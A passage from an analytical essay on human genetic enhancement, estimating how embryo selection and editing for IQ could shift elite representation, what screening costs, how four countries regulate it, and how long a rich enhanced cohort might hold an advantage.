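No existing score explains half the variance. With a score that explains 19 per cent, choosing the highest-scoring one in ten would add about 7 points a round, so a gain of 30 to 50 points would take roughly four to seven rounds, even if every round added as much as the first. A better score would reduce the number of rounds, but tsvibt's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) identifies the cells' chemical marks, not the scores, as the bottleneck.

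Returns would diminish because once every remaining cell carries a useful variant, selecting for it achieves nothing more. Some useful variants would be lost because they sat next to harmful ones on the same chromosome. The scores would also become less accurate, because many of the variants they count have no effect themselves but usually lie near one that does, and each round of shuffling separates more of these pairs.

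Millidge doubts that small genetic effects would keep adding up to IQs in the 300s, and the same doubt applies to an IQ of 200. Supporters often point out that breeders have produced chickens that grow several times faster than their ancestors. This shows that selection can take a trait well beyond its original range, but Gusev replies that farmers choose sires from very large populations, breed new generations quickly and control the animals' surroundings. Farmers can also discard failures, and many fast-growing chickens have trouble walking.

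Selection for IQ could change people's characters too. Gusev cites research that found a genetic correlation of −0.25 between IQ and conscientiousness, and −0.10 between IQ and agreeableness. In other words, variants that raise IQ tend slightly to lower these traits. For a small gain the effect would be negligible. A rough calculation for a gain of 50 points starts by assuming that genes account for half the differences in IQ and 40 per cent of the differences in personality. A gain of 3.3 standard deviations in IQ then requires a genetic shift of 3.3/√0.5, or about 4.7 genetic standard deviations. The expected change in conscientiousness is:

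4.7 × (−0.25) × √0.4 ≈ −0.75 standard deviations

Agreeableness would fall by about 0.3 standard deviations. These would be noticeable changes in traits that restrain people with power, though the calculation extrapolates a long way and the correlations may partly reflect family background. Laboratories could also select for several traits at once, but IQ would then rise less. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* answers worries about side effects by asking whether parents whose child got into Harvard would be sorry because clever children have a slightly higher risk of anorexia. That is a good answer for a gain of 6 IQ points, but not for a gain of 50, which could produce people unlike any that parents have known.

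### Who would make up the cleverest group

A small change in a group's average IQ has its largest effect on the share of the group far above the average. Suppose 1 per cent of a million children receive an enhancement worth 7 IQ points, about what Nucleus claims for the best of ten embryos. About 57 of the 10,000 enhanced children would have IQs above 145, or three standard deviations above the average, as would about 1,336 of the other 990,000. The enhanced children would therefore make up about 4 per cent of those above 145.

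If the same children gained 50 points, their average would be 150. About 6,300 of them would score above 145, making up about 83 per cent of the people above that level. The table also shows their share above lower levels.

| Gain for 1% of children | Share of people above 115 | Share above 130 | Share above 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 7 points | 1.9% | 2.7% | 4% |
| 30 points | 5% | 18% | 54% |
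| 50 points | 6% | 29% | 83% |

The calculation assumes that enhanced children would otherwise have had the same average IQ as everyone else, and that their standard deviation is still 15 points. Neither assumption is quite right. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos makes the children slightly more alike, because it removes those with low scores. If the score explains 19 per cent of the variance, their standard deviation would fall to about 14.5 points, and their share above 145 would be nearer 3 per cent than 4. For strong enhancement the spread is unknown, since the same edits might help some children much more than others.

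The starting average matters more. If the parents who buy screening would have had children with an average IQ of 110 anyway, and those children's scores had the same spread as everyone else's, they would already make up about 7 per cent of people above 145. A gain of 7 points would raise their share to about 19 per cent, so even a small gain could noticeably strengthen a group that was already ahead.

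*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that if IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos and gain two standard deviations (30 points) of IQ, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. About 2 per cent of American babies are conceived through IVF, according to Komando. If all of them gained 30 points, they would make up about 71 per cent of people with IQs above 145, but only about 10 per cent of those above 115. The prediction is right if elite positions go to people with IQs above 145, but if 115 is usually enough, most of the elite would still be people conceived without IVF.

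### Income and office

Smarter people earn more on average. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* cites a 2007 study of Americans by Jay Zagorsky, in which each IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. The middle of that range is about $670 in today's money, so 7 points would be worth about $4,700 a year. But Zagorsky found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth after allowing for other factors. Wealth probably matters more for power than salary does, because people can use it to fund election campaigns and buy newspapers.

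Gusev doubts that IQ causes much of this. A comfortable home might raise both a child's IQ and their later income, in which case choosing an embryo with a higher score would raise the child's income less than you'd expect from the correlation. Comparing siblings largely avoids this problem. In UK Biobank, siblings with higher scores on Herasight's predictor had slightly better jobs and slightly higher family incomes. By those figures, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would move an average person to about the 57th percentile for occupational status and the 55th for income, which is a real advantage but far too small to create a ruling class.

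Sweden has unusually good evidence about the intelligence of top earners, because nearly all young men there used to take an intelligence test for the army. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the scores of 59,000 men to their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. The plateau may not be universal, since *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö) found that average ability in Norway and Finland kept rising among the highest earners.

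Company bosses are cleverer than average but not exceptional. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used Swedish army records on more than a million men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for intelligence, or an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 5 per cent on a combined measure of intelligence, height and a psychologist's assessment of character. For every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred managers had a better combination of these traits than the median chief executive but never ran a large company.

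*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied all of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament, using the army's intelligence test scores for the men. Members of parliament scored roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average man, equal to an IQ of about 110. Politicians also tended to score higher than their brothers, so their advantage did not come only from their families. They did well on the army's leadership assessment too.

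These averages allow a rough estimate of how much enhancement would improve someone's chances of office. Assume that office-holders' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as everyone else's but an average *m* standard deviations higher, and that intelligence itself causes the difference. A gain of *d* standard deviations then multiplies a person's chance of holding office by:

*e*^(*md*)

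*m* is about 0.67 for members of parliament and about 0.95 for chief executives of large companies. A gain of 7 points, or 0.47 standard deviations, would multiply a person's chance of entering parliament by 1.4 and their chance of running a large company by 1.6. If 1 per cent of people had this gain, they would hold about five of the Swedish parliament's 349 seats instead of three or four.

A gain of 50 IQ points would multiply a person's chances of holding a seat by about 9 and of running a large company by about 24. The enhanced 1 per cent would hold about 30 seats and run nearly a fifth of the large companies. They would be greatly overrepresented but far from a majority, even though they would make up 83 per cent of people with IQs above 145. These estimates of their advantage are probably too high if selection for office works as it does now, because office-holders' IQs are likely to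 be less spread out than the population's, which would make each additional point help less as IQ rose.

### People far above average

The Swedish figures describe the intelligence of people who reached the top, whereas studies of gifted children follow very able people to see what positions they reach. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,650 Americans who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at age 13. By about 50, 4.1 per cent of them had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 per cent were lawyers at major firms or organisations. These rates are far higher than in the general population, but more than nine in ten of the group held none of these positions.

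The same researchers followed 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. That rank corresponds to an IQ of about 156, so they are among the closest existing examples of what an average person would be like after strong enhancement. *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013) reports that 44 per cent had doctorates by the age of 38, compared with about 2 per cent of Americans. Many were professors, engineers, doctors or lawyers. Such people have influence, but most don't command anyone outside their workplace.

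Other research on the programme found that within the top 1 per cent, people in the highest quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the lowest. Greater ability therefore still helps far above the level of the average chief executive. This is compatible with the Swedish findings, because people with an IQ of 115 are so much more numerous that they can fill most top posts even if each has a smaller chance of reaching one.

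A few members of a group can also be far more powerful than the average member. Facebook co-founder Mark Zuckerberg and Google co-founder Sergey Brin both attended a Johns Hopkins University programme for gifted children. If ten thousand enhanced people included even two founders of companies that size, those two might hold more power than the rest combined. But people with ordinary intelligence also found companies and take over governments.

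A very high IQ might even be a handicap for a leader. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) compared the IQs of 379 middle managers with their colleagues' ratings of them. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. One explanation is that people find it hard to follow someone who thinks very differently from them. If so, an enhanced elite might find it easier to run its own institutions than to win elections among unenhanced voters.

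Based on all this evidence, the small gains available now, three to seven points, would improve a child's prospects slightly, and much less than having rich parents does. Enhancement would noticeably change who holds power only if people bought it for several generations, or if the group buying it was already well ahead.

We can't tell from the evidence what strong enhancement would do. The Swedish army usually recorded intelligence on a nine-point scale whose top grade included about one man in 25, so men with IQs of 130 and 160 look the same in the data. The American studies include people with IQs above 155, but they grew up scattered across a country where almost nobody was like them. Enhanced people who formed the close community that tsvibt worries about could recommend each other for jobs and agree on whom to support. Employers and voters might also change what they look for. An IQ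 of 115 is enough for most top jobs partly because so few candidates have an IQ of 150. A company that could easily hire people at 150 might start to require it.

Enhanced people who held no office could still have the bargaining power of workers who are hard to replace, such as a country's best weapons designers and cryptographers. They would have that power only as long as no AI could do the same work.

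## Who gets costly medical technologies, and how soon

An enhanced group can dominate the best jobs only while other people's children lack the same enhancement. Supporters of enhancement expect that period to be short, because new technologies usually start expensive and become cheap. Companies have sold embryo screening since 2019, so its prices give some evidence of whether enhancement will follow that pattern.

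### What parents pay

Parents pay separately for IVF and for the screening. D'Agostino puts the starting price of one IVF cycle in the United States at around $15,000, and The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* puts the average at $20,000. Most couples who want a real choice of embryos need more than one cycle. In *The practical guide to superbabies*, GeneSmith (2026) estimates that a woman aged 25 to 35 will need two to four, at $14,000 to $40,000 each. Testing adds $7,000 to $70,000, so most couples would spend between $55,000 and $150,000 in total. GeneSmith works for Herasight but has no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost.

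| Company | Price | Predicts IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | About $1,000 per embryo (2024) | No |
| Orchid | $2,500 per embryo | No |
| Nucleus | About $40,000, including IVF | Yes |
| Herasight | $50,000, or $20,000 for health risks only | Only at the higher price |

These prices have not fallen much so far. Orchid already charged $2,500 per embryo when *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reviewed the field in 2024. The Western Standard reported that Nucleus launched its screening at $5,999, but that price didn't include IVF, so it isn't directly comparable with the price of the present package.

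Parents nearly always pay all of these costs themselves. American insurers don't cover the screening, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, doesn't cover IVF, according to Live Science, so the customers are few and mostly well off. By May 2026 the companies had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).

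A commenter on GeneSmith's guide objected to Herasight's two prices. Once the company has read an embryo's DNA, the commenter argued, predicting its IQ probably costs almost nothing extra, yet customers who pay $20,000 don't get the prediction. The commenter accepted that rich people would get the technology first, but thought that withholding IQ prediction in particular looked like the start of a bad long-term policy. Herasight could instead sell its newest predictor to the rich and give everyone else an older one that was nearly as good. The more expensive package does include other services, such as sequencing the extended family, and the commenter admitted to not knowing the company's finances. But if the complaint is right, cheaper technology alone won't bring IQ prediction to poorer customers, because the cost of producing the prediction isn't what keeps it from them now.

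The price also depends on location. Another commenter had her eggs collected and frozen at a clinic in Brno, Czech Republic, for less than €2,000 including the drugs. The same clinic lists IVF at about €3,300. So a large part of what American patients pay is for something other than the technology.

### Rules in four countries

Apart from ordinary consumer protection, the United States has no general law on embryo screening and no federal body that oversees it, according to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*. The bioethicist Henry Greely told D'Agostino that the obvious place to regulate screening would be the country's 500 or so IVF clinics. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has almost no experience with these clinics and may lack the authority to regulate them. Congress is stricter about embryo editing. A clause in the annual budget bars the FDA from considering any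 clinical trial that involves embryos with deliberate heritable changes. Preventive, the embryo-editing company that Sam Altman backs, has looked at the United Arab Emirates as a possible location.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not offer polygenic screening at this time, and that it should be used only in research supervised by an ethics board. Its full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), puts selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. ASRM worries that the scores mislead patients. For example, screening might cut a child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 per cent, but the disease is so rare that this is a drop of only 0.12 percentage points. ASRM also objects that only people who can afford the service will get it. But its guidance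 is not law, and the companies continue to sell screening.

Polygenic screening of embryos is illegal in the United Kingdom. Thompson, who runs the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, explains the regulator's position in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*. The law allows embryo tests only for listed purposes, such as checking for a serious inherited disease that runs in the family. Clinics also may not choose an embryo based on screening done abroad.

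Some British couples have found a way round this. Clinics may legally test embryos for chromosomal abnormalities, and newer versions of the test often involve sequencing. BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* reports that patients have obtained the data, sent it to American companies, then asked their clinic to transfer a particular embryo. Chromosome tests give only a crude reading of the DNA, but Herasight has a method that fills in the gaps by sequencing both parents in detail. Thompson replies that patients have no automatic right to the raw data. If they get it anyway, they needn't tell the clinic why they prefer one embryo to another. Cristina Hickman, who founded a London clinic and alerted the regulator to the problem, doubts that a judge would make them accept an embryo they didn't choose. She wants Parliament to legalise screening for inherited illness.

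Germany allows embryo testing only for severe hereditary diseases, and an ethics committee must approve it first. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* attributes this strictness partly to the memory of Nazi eugenics. French clinics may test only for the specific condition a family is worried about. Public insurance pays for up to four IVF cycles with this testing at five accredited centres, according to the University of Montpellier's *Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis and Chromosomal Abnormalities*. French citizens therefore have fairly equal access to this narrow test, whereas access to the broader testing available in the United States is very unequal.

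A ban on embryo screening means fewer people use it, but those who still do are likely to be richer, because they have to pay for flights and foreign clinics. GeneSmith advises Australians to travel abroad, after several acquaintances there failed to get their embryos' data from a testing company. This travel matters little now because the gains from screening are small, but with strong enhancement it would give the rich the head start that tsvibt fears.

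### How many people would use it

Open access would spread enhancement widely only if most parents wanted it. *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,467 American and 623 Chinese adults. The researchers asked roughly half the Americans which tests they would want if they were having fertility treatment. The most popular test was for heart disease, at 79 per cent, followed by low IQ at 65, antisocial behaviour at 58 and impaired vision at 55, according to the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos*.

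The other Americans had no choice about receiving the information. They saw the genetic risks of two embryos at a time and had to pick one. An above-average risk of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen than one with an average risk. The gap was 36 points for antisocial behaviour, 32 for low IQ and 19 for impaired vision. The Chinese results were similar, with slightly larger gaps. So people who hesitate to ask for an IQ prediction may still act on one if a clinic gives it to them. This suggests that use could spread quickly if clinics put IQ in their standard reports.

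The choices were hypothetical, and the survey presented every risk in the same clear format, although real predictions of behaviour are much weaker. Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ. Earlier surveys asked about choosing high IQ, which may be why they found less support. In one of them, reported by BioNews, 43 per cent of Americans were willing to screen embryos for intelligence, and a third would edit an embryo's genes to improve the child's chances of getting into university. Opinion elsewhere may be quite different. Among Muslim undergraduates in Malaysia, 55 per cent opposed embryo screening and 20.5 per cent supported it, according to *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*.

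Parents can take up a free test quickly. In 2004 Denmark became the first country to offer all pregnant women free screening for Down syndrome, and D'Agostino reports that the number of children born with the condition halved and has stayed at about that level. But that screening requires little of a woman who is already pregnant, and follow-up tests give a definite answer. Embryo screening requires weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation, which puts about 1 per cent of women in hospital, by GeneSmith's estimate. Even if it were free, many couples who could conceive naturally would probably not go through this to add three points to their child's IQ, though they might for thirty.

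### How prices fell elsewhere

Other expensive medical technologies give some idea of how long poorer people might have to wait.

| Technology | Early price | Later price | Wait for poorer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF in the United States | About $8,000 a cycle in the early 1990s (about $19,000 in today's money) | $15,000 to $20,000 | Over 40 years so far |
| HIV combination therapy | $10,000 to $15,000 a year in the late 1990s | Under $45 a year in poor countries by 2023 | About 20 years until half of all people with HIV had treatment |
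| Gene therapy for sickle cell disease | $2.2 million or $3.1 million in 2023 | Confidential discounts for some public insurers | No end in sight in most of Africa |
| Wegovy, a GLP-1 weight-loss drug | $1,349 a month in 2021 | $349 a month for Americans paying cash in late 2025 | About five years until patents ended in India and China |
| Sequencing a person's genome | $350,000 in 2007 | A few hundred dollars by about 2020 | 10 to 15 years in rich countries |

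IVF, which embryo screening requires, is the most discouraging precedent. A cycle costs about as much as it did in the early 1990s after inflation, although much higher success rates have lowered the cost per baby. Doctors and embryologists do much of the work by hand, and their wages don't fall as technology improves. Access depends mainly on who pays. Since 1995 Israel's national health insurance has paid for IVF until a woman has two children, normally up to age 45. About 5 per cent of Israeli babies are born through IVF, compared with about 2 per cent of American ones, although both countries had their first IVF births in the early 1980s. Yet Israel bans polygenic screening, so even a government that funds IVF generously may not want to fund enhancement.

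The largest price fall that mattered to poor people was in HIV drugs. Combination therapy began saving lives in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 of the roughly six million people who urgently needed it in low- and middle-income countries were receiving it. Indian law did not then recognise patents on medicines themselves, so the Indian company Cipla could legally make copies, and in 2001 it offered them to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. That was still far more than many African governments spent on health per person. Most patients got the drugs only after foreign donors, above all the United States and the Global Fund, started paying for them, and millions of people died during the delay.

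The delay has become shorter for newer HIV drugs. In June 2025, American regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. Its price was over $28,000 a year, but generic manufacturers have agreed to sell it for about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027. The delay shortened because activists, donors and manufacturers had already built a system for supplying HIV drugs cheaply, and because an epidemic gave rich countries a reason to help. Few donors are likely to treat lack of access to a three-point IQ gain as an emergency.

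The sickle cell treatments are technologically closer to enhancement. One of them, Casgevy, uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, send them away for editing, and destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy before returning the edited cells. The patient spends weeks in hospital. About half of Americans with the disease are on Medicaid, and the federal government has negotiated discounts for states, with refunds if the treatment fails. England's health service agreed in 2025 to treat about 50 patients a year. But more than three-quarters of babies with the disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could provide the treatment even if the edited cells were free.

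Wegovy became cheaper for different reasons. Its American price fell because Eli Lilly sold a competing drug, pharmacies made their own versions during a shortage, and the government pressured the manufacturers. Barber and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a month's supply of semaglutide, Wegovy's active ingredient, could be made and sold at a profit for less than $5 in the form used for diabetes. The main patents expired in India, China and Brazil in 2026, which opened those markets to cheaper copies, but the American patents last until about 2032. Poorer Americans may therefore wait longer for cheap copies than middle-class Indians.

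Genome sequencing is the best example for people who expect enhancement to become cheap. It is mostly automated, manufacturers compete, and the machines improved so quickly that the price fell about a thousandfold in little more than a decade. Sequencing an embryo is harder, because a laboratory has only a few cells and must copy their DNA many times without introducing errors. That explains some of the difference between the few hundred dollars for ordinary sequencing and Orchid's $2,500, but probably not all of it.

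Embryo screening requires both sequencing and IVF. Sequencing has become cheap but IVF is still expensive, so the price of screening will probably fall towards the price of IVF and stay there until someone automates IVF or governments pay for it. Lab-made eggs might eventually help too, since women would no longer need hormone injections and an operation to collect their eggs.

### Whether governments would pay

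Using screening for all 3.6 million American births a year would cost about $200 billion to $540 billion at GeneSmith's prices, or roughly 4 to 10 per cent of the country's health spending. At $10,000 a birth, which seems possible given the Czech prices, it would cost $36 billion.

A government might recover some of this in tax. Zagorsky's estimate of the link between IQ and income implies that a gain of 3 points is worth about $2,000 a year, or $80,000 over a working life of 40 years. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, the government would receive $20,000. That is twice the cost of a $10,000 treatment, but much less than the $55,000 that GeneSmith gives as the lowest usual cost. The $20,000 is a high estimate because it assumes that IQ causes the whole difference in income, ignores the 20-year wait for the revenue, and includes income that one person gains by getting a job instead of someone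 else, which adds nothing to total tax revenue. So governments would have little financial reason to pay for the small gains available now. Strong enhancement could bring in far more tax per child, which would give them a good reason to pay for everyone.

### Cheap materials and expensive treatments

Supporters of embryo editing have another reason to expect wide access. Editing an embryo would take at most a few microlitres of the editing agents, which are cheap. Researchers need large, costly genetic databases to identify which variants to change, but they can reuse the data for every later customer. Everything else becomes cheaper as more people buy it. Some of these supporters concede that the technology will almost certainly increase inequality at first, and a rapid increase is one of their biggest worries, but they expect the increase to be temporary.

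Sceptics reply that the price of a medical treatment depends little on the price of its materials. Companies charge more to recover the cost of the trials that regulators require. Rules that make it expensive to enter the market protect the first company there, and rules about who may perform a procedure limit the number of clinics. A company without competitors can then charge whatever the richest customers will pay.

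Casgevy and Wegovy are both evidence for the sceptics' view. But patents last 20 years from filing, and trials usually take up several of those years, so a patent monopoly on a new treatment typically lasts 10 to 15 years after it goes on sale. The inequality it causes is temporary, as the supporters say, though it lasts long enough for hundreds of thousands of rich children to be born with an advantage. Trade secrets could last longer because, unlike patents, they have no fixed term. Herasight, for example, doesn't publish how it calculates its scores.

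Looser regulation might not help either. It might bring in competitors and lower the price, but parents couldn't tell for 20 years whether an edit worked, so a cheap clinic could sell them one that did nothing or caused harm. Rich parents could better afford expert advice about which clinics to avoid.

### Ceilings and moving targets

Public health researchers have two general accounts of what happens to inequality when a new treatment arrives. The first is the inverse equity hypothesis, which the Brazilian epidemiologist Cesar Victora and his colleagues proposed in 2000 after studying child health in Brazil. It holds that richer families benefit first from a new health programme, so inequality rises, and that it falls only when the rich have gained nearly all they can and the poor begin to catch up. In 2018 Victora and colleagues tested the idea with 286 national surveys of how many women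 gave birth in a clinic or hospital. The richest were far ahead of everyone else where few women did so, and the poorest were far behind where most did. Because no group can go above 100 per cent, the gap closes as the poorest catch up.

The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan are less optimistic. In 1995 they argued that wealth is a "fundamental cause" of health, because money, knowledge, power and social connections help people avoid whatever is killing people at the time. When one way of gaining an advantage disappears, people can use the same resources to find another. For example, Chang and Lauderdale found in 2009 that richer Americans used to have higher cholesterol than poorer ones. After statins became available, richer Americans had lower cholesterol, because they were quicker to use the drugs.

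Victora's account fits any single version of an enhancement, because both its use and its benefit have a ceiling. Embryo screening can't reach more than 100 per cent of children. GeneSmith puts the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 8 IQ points today and 13 with a perfect predictor. Once rich families reach 13 points, spending more on the same method will gain them little, and other families can catch up.

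Link and Phelan's account suits a series of versions. If the best available enhancement improves by *v* IQ points a year, and poorer families get each version *D* years after richer ones, children born in the same year will differ by:

*v* × *D*

If a technology improves by half a point a year and each improvement reaches poorer children 20 years after rich ones, the gap stays at 10 points. It closes only if progress stops or the delay shrinks. Suppose instead that screening starts at 8 points and improves at the same rate until it reaches its ceiling of 13. Rich children would reach 13 after 10 years. Poorer children would get nothing for the first 20 years, then 8 points, and would reach 13 after 30 years, when the gap would disappear.

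Intelligence is also worth more to some people if others have less of it. A child who can concentrate better learns more regardless of how other children do, but a university with 1,000 places will reject the same number of applicants even if all of them gain 10 IQ points. Parents who want their child to come first would therefore have a reason to buy the next enhancement as soon as everyone else had the current one. They have no such reason to seek a stronger vaccine when their neighbours get the ordinary one. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that companies such as Herasight already press parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

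Political power depends even more on being ahead of others, so Link and Phelan's account is more worrying for this question. Their account best fits repeated selection and editing, because these technologies might keep improving for decades before human biology set a limit. Victora's account is probably right for the screening on sale now, provided somebody pays for poorer families to use it.

### How long a first cohort would lead

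Suppose strong enhancement arrives, only the rich can afford it for *D* years, and then everyone can. People born to rich families in those years will keep their advantage over others of the same age for life, but they won't have it over people born later, once everyone can afford enhancement. If people typically reach the most senior jobs at about 45, the first enhanced people will reach them about 45 years after the method arrives. They will then have about *D* years in those jobs before they face equally intelligent rivals from every class.

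By tsvibt's fastest estimate, the first strongly enhanced children might be born in 2032. If others got access 20 years after the rich, the first rich children would begin to reach senior posts at 45, in 2077, and their rivals would join them in 2097. The last members of the rich cohort would retire at 65, in 2117. Company founders might become powerful at 25 instead of 45, but their rivals could too, so the lead would still last about 20 years.

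The other technologies suggest a delay of 10 to 20 years in a rich country where patents expire, companies compete or the government pays. The delay could exceed 40 years where the treatment depends on expensive specialists and nobody subsidises it, as with American IVF. Poor countries would probably wait longer still. These are rough guesses from a few cases, none of which involved a product that gives its users a political advantage.

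Twenty years is about the length of one political career at the top. That may be long enough to do lasting damage, but the first cohort could close off access only if its members, or their parents, were in charge before the delay ended. They could then prolong it without openly banning anyone else's enhancement, by opposing public funding, extending patents or tightening safety rules in ways that only expensive clinics could meet. The cohort's members would take office 45 years after the method arrived. If the delay was 20 years, ordinary families would by then have been using enhancement for 25 years, and the oldest of their enhanced children would already be voting.

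The parents may be the greater danger because they are already rich and could lobby against public funding from the first year, without waiting for their children to grow up.

### Access and control

People can have access to a technology without any control over it. In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and HIV clinics in several African countries closed or cut their services. The drugs were as cheap as before, but patients' access to them depended on decisions made in Washington.

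AI has also become widely accessible, and much faster than any of these treatments did. Within three years of its launch, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, most of whom paid nothing. But most users depend on a company that can change the model or cut them off.

A company that sells genetic enhancement has most of its control before the child is born. It decides which traits to predict and how much to charge, and parents may be unable to check its scores. It has no such control over the child after birth. Universal access to genetic enhancement would therefore spread power more widely than universal access to AI that runs on a few companies' computers.
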